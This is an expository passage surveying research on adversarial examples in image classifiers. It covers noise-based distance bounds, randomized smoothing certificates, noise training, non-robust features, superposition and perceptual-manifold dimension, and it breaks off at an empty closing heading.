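
Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a correctly classified image. Suppose also that the boundary is flat, so that all the errors lie on the far side of a plane. Mathematicians call this region a half-space. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the plane can carry the image across it, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

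d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent error rate when σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. With three input values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the error. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

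Reducing the error rate increases this distance only slowly. If the classifier misclassified one noisy copy in a million, the nearest error would still be only 0.48 away. A model can therefore make almost no errors on random noise and still have an adversarial example nearby.

To test whether neural networks follow the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate for each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and others on noisy images, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than the formula predicted.

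The formula can be far off for a particular image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. However, an untargeted attack found an error of a different class at only 0.024.

Like the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the formula only relates two measurements of the same boundary. It doesn't explain why training leaves the boundary so close to the data.

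### What holds for any model

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error. If errors make up a share μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, the median distance is at most

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space. For any other arrangement with the same error rate, the median distance is the same or smaller. With a 1 per cent error rate and σ at 0.1, at least half of all noisy images must be within 0.23 of an error.

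The theorem does not give the same guarantee for the clean image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond that. About 1 per cent of noise samples with σ = 0.1 are longer than 5.71, so the error rate is again 1 per cent. The typical noisy image is 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, so it has no adversarial example close to it.

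Only the argument about noisy images is therefore a proof, since the one about clean images depends on the finding that real boundaries resemble flat ones. For five networks, Ford and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD on each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. The median distances to an error were already close to the theorem's limit, so these networks could not become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. With σ at 0.6, for example, a median distance of 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

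### Training on the average and on the worst case

Although errors in noise and adversarial examples are closely linked, training on noisy images gave little protection against adversarial examples in the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel lowered the FGSM error rate only from 89.4 to 86.2 per cent, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9 per cent. When the noise was instead a random value between −0.25 and +0.25 for each pixel, the error rate was 90.4 per cent.

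Such noise barely changes the loss that training minimises, so it has little effect on the model's weights. For the 10,000-pixel linear classifier from the previous section, with epsilon at 0.01, an aimed perturbation raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974, while random signs leave the average loss at 0.474 to three decimal places.

Adversarial training instead uses the most harmful perturbation it can find for each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

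choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is an attack, in practice PGD run on each image in a batch. The outer step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels. The trainer then attacks the updated model to produce examples for the next batch. With ten PGD steps per image, this takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

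Training on noise has the same outer step but replaces the inner maximum with an average over random perturbations. The average loss can be low even when rare perturbations are very harmful, which a low maximum would rule out. However, PGD may not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though a few isolated perturbations could still be worse.

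That conclusion has held up fairly well. The accuracy originally reported under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46 per cent, and later testing with AutoAttack gave 44 per cent.

### Why noise training helps in some tests

Ford and colleagues nevertheless found that training on Gaussian noise moved the boundary further from clean images. Adversarial training moved it further still, but noise training reduced errors on noisy images more. The study looked at very different distances from the MNIST experiment, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

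Random signs of ±0.25 have a standard deviation of 0.25 in any given direction. If the boundary is flat, a model that misclassifies 1 per cent of images with this noise has its nearest error about 0.58 away. An FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of 0.25 can have an l2 length of 7 on an MNIST digit, and most of that length can point towards the boundary. Noise training could therefore move the boundary from 0.2 to 0.6 without visibly changing the FGSM error rate. Ford and colleagues searched only up to a distance of 1, a range in which such a gain is easy to see.

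The experiments also used different data and networks, so this may be only part of the explanation. But it shows how noise can give real protection against very small l2 perturbations and almost none against a large l-infinity budget.

Noise training doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ at 0.15, and it classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images. Robustness to noise also doesn't carry over to every other kind of distortion. On images with severely altered contrast, an ordinary network classified 85.7 per cent correctly, an adversarially trained one 55.3 per cent, and one trained on noise with σ up to 0.1 only 19.4 per cent.

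MNIST is an exception to the link between the two failures. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ at 0.3 was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for the ordinary network. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can resist small l-infinity changes by learning a threshold that they do not cross. Larger random changes can cross it. The resulting boundary is far from flat, so the half-space formula does not apply.

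### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the model is used, and provides a proof that no small perturbation can change the answer. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and outputs the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method. If the winning class receives a share p of the votes, and p is more than one half, no perturbation with an l2 size below

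R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. This distance is the certified radius. It can be somewhat larger if the defender also knows that the remaining votes are split among several classes.

If σ is 0.1 and the correct class gets 99 per cent of the votes, the certified radius is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. Ford and colleagues got the same number from a 1 per cent error rate because both calculations use a half-space. They assumed that the errors fill a half-space, while Cohen and colleagues proved that a half-space is the worst case for the vote.

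Their proof uses the fact that moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that 99 per cent of the original cloud receives the correct label. The attacker gains most if the remaining 1 per cent lies beyond a plane perpendicular to δ, on the side the cloud moves towards. Moving the image by 0.1 then reduces the correct share to 91 per cent, by 0.2 to 63 per cent, and by 0.23 to 50 per cent. Any other arrangement of the errors would leave the correct class with at least as large a share.

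The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying classifier may still misclassify images within the certified radius. If that classifier is linear and has two classes, voting changes none of its answers, and the certified radius is the distance to its decision boundary. Smoothing is useful only when the classifier is accurate in noise, so defenders usually have to train it on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply if the classifier was trained only on clean images.

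No one can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the defender estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to estimate its share. They replaced the estimate with a lower bound, chosen so that the certificate would be wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Even when all 100,000 votes went to the same class, this bound limited the radius they could certify to about 3.8σ.

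### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The table compares the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues with those in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Brackets show the same model's accuracy on unaltered images.

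| l2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

A perturbation with an l2 size of 1.0 could change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify and so lowers accuracy on unaltered ones.

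Much of the improvement since 2019 comes from placing a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier, which then receives images that look almost clean. But the diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so its output can differ from the original image in ways that cause the classifier to make mistakes. Hedayatnia and colleagues took random noise, adjusted it by one gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and trained the classifier on the result. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 59 per cent after training on denoised images without the adjustment. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the five-point difference could be due to chance, but the method did better at all six radii they tried.

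Training on aimed perturbations can thus improve a defence based on random noise. The effect is larger on CIFAR-10, where, according to the same paper, training the classifier on adversarial examples made against the smoothed model raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 43 to 63.4 per cent.

Certification is slow, taking Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Adding a diffusion model takes longer still. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that a pipeline with one took about eight times as long as plain smoothing. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds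 per image, though the model gave no answer for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close.

Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. On several benchmarks, its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy obtained by sampling. This method takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The calibration assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an attacker can violate that assumption by submitting an already altered image. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier's votes on nearby images, not to the faster network's outputs for them.

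Other certificates need no random sampling. A Lipschitz bound K limits how much a model's score can change per unit of distance, so an input with score g has a certified radius of at least |g|/K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks with a known bound, which can certify an input in one forward pass. These networks are less accurate on ImageNet than smoothed models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled one to two billion parameters and reached a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1.0, and 41.0 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. Smoothing reaches 64 per cent and 79 per cent respectively, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

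### Budgets that limit each pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is poorly suited to l-infinity budgets. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the defender knows only the vote shares, the set of perturbations the method can certify is exactly an l2 ball. To cover an l-infinity budget of ε, the ball's radius must be at least ε√d, the l2 size of a perturbation that changes all d input values by ε.

The required radius is 1.7 for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and 6.1 for the ImageNet budget of 4/255 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The ImageNet figure is twice the largest radius in the table, where certified accuracy was already down to 29 per cent. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying a radius of 6.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, well over the full range from black to white. A certified radius of 1.0 on a photograph of this size guarantees safety only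 up to a change of about two-thirds of a brightness level in every value.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. A 224 by 224 image has 16 times as many pixels as a 56 by 56 one. Averaging each block of 16 pixels would reduce the noise by a factor of four, so a classifier could tolerate noise four times as strong. The certified radius would grow by the same factor, as does √d, so the guarantee in brightness levels would stay about the same, provided the classifier makes good use of the extra pixels.

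### Noise inside the network

Smoothing adds independent noise of equal strength to every pixel. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, asked whether noise protects a network better when its structure matches the network's weaknesses. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and recorded how attacks changed the values in its second layer. From these changes they calculated a covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

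The table shows accuracy under four attacks, with epsilon at 0.16, for three kinds of noise with the same total variance. Equal noise had the same strength in every unit, scaled noise gave each unit its own strength, and correlated noise also reproduced how the units varied together.

| Attack | No noise | Equal noise | Scaled noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
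| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| Fast gradient method | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

Correlated noise varies most along the directions in which attacks move the layer's values, so retraining makes the later layers insensitive to those directions. Equal noise varies mostly in other directions. The benefit of correlated noise depends on the layer. In the first layer, with epsilon at 0.1, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 56 per cent with scaled noise and 49 per cent with correlated noise.

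Preble and colleagues also measured how the layer responded to images with plain Gaussian noise, and the resulting covariance protected the network about as well as the covariance from adversarial examples. With epsilon at 0.18, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 33 per cent with the covariance from noise and 25 per cent with the covariance from the attack. A likely reason is that the early layers amplify some directions much more than others, so unstructured noise in the image becomes structured inside the network. This fits the argument that random and adversarial errors are related.

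Adversarial training still protected networks better than noise did. With epsilon at 0.1, an adversarially trained network was 74 per cent accurate under PGD, compared with 57 per cent for a network with correlated noise. Strong noise also reduced accuracy on clean images. The figures for noisy networks may be too high, because an attack that follows the gradient from a single noisy run is weaker than one that averages the gradients from many runs.

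### Noise as a test

Because errors in noise and adversarial examples are related, Ford and colleagues suggest testing new defences on images with Gaussian noise. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden their gradients, including image compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in noise. The test takes little compute and needs no attack, but it can pass a weak defence or fail a useful one. Goodfellow and colleagues' networks had trained on noise and still failed against FGSM, while the adversarially trained MNIST network would fail the noise test despite its resistance to small perturbations.

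Noise has also seemed a promising way to detect adversarial examples. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and a clean image is 0.23 from it. If the noise has σ = 0.1, 99 per cent of noisy copies keep the correct label. An attacker looking for the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary, where nearly half of the noisy copies get the correct label. If the boundary curves around the region of errors, more than half may do so, and a majority vote among them would give the correct label. A detector can therefore add noise to each input and reject those whose labels or scores are unstable.

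An attacker who knows about the detector can push the input further past the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.46 puts the input as far past the boundary as the clean image was on the correct side, so 99 per cent of the noisy copies keep the wrong label. The input then looks as stable as a clean one, though the perturbation is still only about a twelfth as long as the noise on a CIFAR-10 photograph.

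More elaborate detectors have failed in a similar way. In 2019 Kevin Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that adds noise to an input and measures how its logits shift, because the logits of adversarial examples tended to move back towards the correct class. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues soon evaded it by optimising adversarial examples until their logits resembled those of clean images. Randomised smoothing withstands such adaptive attacks within its certified radius, because its proof covers every perturbation that small, even those designed with full knowledge of the classifier and the noise distribution.

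## What adversarial perturbations contain that random noise does not

The shape of a decision boundary explains why adversarial perturbations can be much smaller than random ones, but not why training leaves a network sensitive to particular directions. These directions could be accidents of one network's weights or could correspond to patterns that people cannot see but that help classify real images.

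### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial perturbations alter patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

the average over (x, y) of y · f(x) is greater than 0

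It is also robust if it still points to the correct class, on average, after the most harmful perturbation within the budget:

the average over (x, y) of [the minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] is greater than 0

A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

Suppose each image has only two values. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Either value alone identifies the class. If an attacker may change each value by up to 0.2, a cat's first value stays at 0.8 or more, so that feature is robust. The second value can fall from 0.1 to −0.1, the value for a dog, so that feature is non-robust.

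Ordinary training only reduces the loss on unaltered images, so it does not favour the robust feature. A network that multiplies the first value by 1 and the second by 10 gives a cat a score of 2. The attack lowers the score to −0.2, which changes the output to "dog", even though the network could have relied on the first value alone.

### Training on wrong labels

To test whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else that could help it:

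1. They trained a first network on ordinary images.
2. They perturbed each training image slightly until this network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the l2 budget was 0.5.
3. They gave the altered image the label of that wrong class, although it still looked like the original.
4. They trained a new network on these images and labels, then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

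In one version they chose each wrong class at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so all the cats might be labelled "deer". The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

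Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed labels is more surprising, because everything a person can see in those training images is matched to the wrong label. In the two-value example, an attacked cat becomes (0.8, −0.1) with the label "dog", and an attacked dog becomes (−0.8, 0.1) with the label "cat". A new network will get every clean image wrong if it learns from the first value, and every one right if it learns from the second.

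The new network would learn nothing of this kind from random noise, because the noise is unrelated to the new label. If we add or subtract 0.2 at random, a cat's second value becomes 0.3 or −0.1, which still averages 0.1. On average, both features still indicate "cat" while the image is labelled "dog", so the network would learn to call cats dogs. If the labels were random, nothing in the image would be related to them, and accuracy would stay near chance.

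Aiming a perturbation at a model doesn't guarantee that it contains features useful for classifying clean images either. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) consider a network that gives a large weight to a direction with no bearing on real images. An attacker could exploit that weight, and a second network could learn the same direction from the relabelled images, but the direction would not help it classify clean ones.

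The experiment with random labels is flawed because an attack also moves robust features slightly towards the new label, which may be enough to learn from when the labels are otherwise random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on clean images when trained with random labels, but only 6.8 per cent, which is below chance, when trained with fixed labels. The 43.7 per cent from the fixed-label experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 per cent from the random-label one.

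*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggests instead that the new network is copying the first one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be reproducing the first one's weights. It could be copying the first one's features, but that would help it classify clean images only if those features were useful, so the two explanations are closer than they first appear.

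The result extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, with random target classes and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Accuracy on clean images was 59.2 per cent for tissue samples, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and 81.6 per cent for pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

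They also measured how accuracy changes when adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent on the tissue samples, but rose from 24.9 to 45.8 per cent on images with blur, noise and other distortions. Non-robust features seem to be useful mainly when new images closely resemble the training data.

The usefulness of non-robust features may also depend on how a network learns. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that they help only networks trained on labelled examples. The paper also identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features can mislead a network even without an attacker.

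### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no useful feature at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built them by attacking one CIFAR-10 network while keeping ten others correct. The others had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The attack looks for the δ that minimises

L(f, x + δ, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

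Here f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the target class and y is the correct one. A feature that all the networks use would change the other ten networks' answers too, so the second term pushes the search towards weaknesses that only f has.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels and an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on the examples |
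|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples gave the shifted label to 75.9 per cent of clean images. It had learned to recognise the visible objects and label them wrongly, as we would expect if the perturbations were random noise. These perturbations give other networks about as little to learn from as noise does, yet they fool the attacked network almost every time.

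Nakkiran also designed a task whose data have no fragile pattern to exploit. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a deep network had fitted 99.9 per cent of 10,000 training examples, an adversarial change of 0.01 per pixel, a tenth of the largest noise in the images, changed its output for almost every test image.

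The cause was overfitting. The network's output had to change very quickly over short distances to give isolated training images their wrong labels. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They point out that models also learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer. This supports the shared-features explanation of transfer.

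### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this link between transfer and features into a measurement. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and different random starting weights, and averaged the four sets of class probabilities. Their measure for an adversarial example is

distance between the average outputs for the original and altered images / typical distance between the average outputs for clean images of the two classes

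The Jensen-Shannon distance is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. Suppose the outputs for clean cat and dog images are typically 0.8 apart. If an altered cat image makes the attacked network answer "dog" but moves the average output of the other four by only 0.04, the measure is 0.04/0.8, or 0.05. Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug. A measure near 1 means that, for the other networks, the altered image differs from the original about as much as a dog image differs from a cat image.

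They checked the idea by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring adversarial images, as they had with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label in 95 per cent of cases, whereas 86 per cent of the examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. A bug depends on precise pixel values, so even a random alteration usually removes it.

The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with a measure below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

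| l-infinity budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

On an ordinary network, bugs account for most of PGD's successes at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. More bugs exist at 8/255 than PGD finds. Nakkiran produced them for nearly every image by searching for them, while PGD tends to use the whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough.

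SAM reduced the share of bugs without making the features more robust. Changing the features took an average l-infinity perturbation of 0.013 after either SAM or ordinary training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. SAM affected the two kinds of weakness differently, which is good evidence that they are separate.

The measure counts a pattern as a feature only if several networks share it, so a useful pattern that only one network had learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

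Robust and non-robust features may also be hard to separate. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network had a robust accuracy of 42.2 per cent at 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 used features, so non-robust features had returned. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already presented evidence that ordinary networks entangle robust and non-robust features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that perturbations also alter features that people use.

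### Features that share dimensions

One possible explanation comes from how a network stores features. Researchers often model each feature as a direction in a hidden layer, and the layer's values as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with 500 units can hold at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition, but then each feature slightly changes the readings of others. These unwanted changes are called interference.

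Suppose an input has three numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network has to squeeze the three numbers into two dimensions, and it uses these directions:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.6, −0.8)

It adds up the directions, weighted by the evidence, and scores each class by multiplying the total by that class's direction. The first two scores are

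z₁ = x₁ + 0.6x₃ and z₂ = x₂ − 0.8x₃

For the input (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the first two scores are 0.36 and 0.52 and the third is −0.2, so the network correctly chooses class 2. An attacker who may change each number by 0.05 raises the first, lowers the second and raises the third, which gives (0.35, 0.55, 0.15). Class 2 still has by far the most evidence, but the first two scores are now 0.44 and 0.43, so the network chooses class 1.

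The attack succeeds only because of the third number, which should not affect the choice between the first two classes. In three dimensions, with the directions at right angles, class 2 would still lead by 0.2. Of the eight possible combinations of signs for the changes, only the attacker's combination causes an error.

As with pixels, the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of features. Suppose interference from each of 100 features changes a score by 0.1 per unit, with half of the features raising the score and half lowering it. If every feature changes by 0.05 in a random direction, the score typically moves by 0.05, but if the directions are chosen so that every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 0.5.

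How the directions are arranged matters, as well as how many there are. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, the third number would affect the first two scores equally, and the network would always classify inputs correctly.

### How strong the evidence for superposition is

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When few features are present at a time, interference rarely matters, so the networks learn to store more of them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features appeared and found that networks that stored more features per unit were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, which again shows that the arrangement of features matters.

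The effect also ran in the other direction, with adversarial training reducing the number of features per unit. For these small networks, this is fairly strong evidence of causation, but it is not conclusive, because changing how often features appear also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested.

The evidence for real networks is much weaker because no one can yet directly set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large set, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the values from robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition, but something else about robust networks could make their values easier to reconstruct.

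PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers, as we would expect if attackers use many interfering features. But FGSM examples activated only 1.02 times as many there, and the experiment did not include random noise of the same size.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger versions of the task in the three-number example. They calculated that the best attack under an l2 budget changes each number in proportion to

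vᵢ · (v for the wrong class − v for the correct class)

For the example, the formula gives (1, −1, 1.4), so the attacker should change the supposedly irrelevant third number the most. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.00 for random directions. The close match is partly expected, because these networks are linear and PGD follows the gradient, which the formula essentially describes.

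A better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network then stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the output also changed the correct answer. This shows that compression causes the vulnerability in this task.

Stevinson and colleagues also explain why perturbations transfer between some networks. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their directions differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes were strongly correlated in the data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

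They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. If interference shapes an attack, the overlaps between class directions should predict how the attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions had to represent ten classes in them and classified 59 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the network with ten. Interference between classes in this layer therefore explains little about attacks on the second, more ordinary network, though features in earlier layers may interfere too. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

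### Regions that spread through the input space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class more than 90 per cent probability. They sample it by starting from an image of random pixels and following the gradient until the probability passes that threshold.

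They estimate the number of dimensions these samples fill with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 for each class, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class it was about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave similar results, even for a prompt made of random letters. Most of the samples look like noise to people.

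Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region which spreads through nearly every dimension must pass close to any image, including images of other classes. They illustrate this with a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The ellipsoid does not extend into the other D − d dimensions, and each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance between it and a random point. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

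A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, which is about four times the l2 size of the largest perturbation allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The simulation shows the direction of the effect, but its distances are longer than those in real attacks.

### Whether dimension is a cause or a symptom

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and these manifolds lay further from random images. The most robust networks still averaged about 250 dimensions per class. Samples from their manifolds looked like recognisable animals only for a few classes with especially few dimensions, such as deer (80) and dogs (133).

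The correlation is clear, but none of the networks was trained to have fewer dimensions. Most had some form of adversarial training, which pushes wrong classes away from the training images. That could have caused the drop in dimension.

The sampling method also links the ratio to the distance each sample moves. The starting images are random pixels, so they already vary in all 3,072 dimensions. If a short step is enough to make the network confident, the finished samples are still almost random and the ratio stays near 3,072. The ratio falls if every sample has to move a long way and pick up the same patterns. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect a short distance.

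High dimension does not necessarily make a classifier vulnerable. A linear classifier is confident about everything beyond a certain plane, and that region has the full number of dimensions however far the plane is from the images. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.2 per cent even though its classes had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people recognise many images of cats, such as drawings and noisy pictures, that are not in a set of photographs.

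On this evidence, dimension looks more like a symptom than a cause. A stronger test would be to reduce the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and measure whether robustness improves.

### Where the accounts agree

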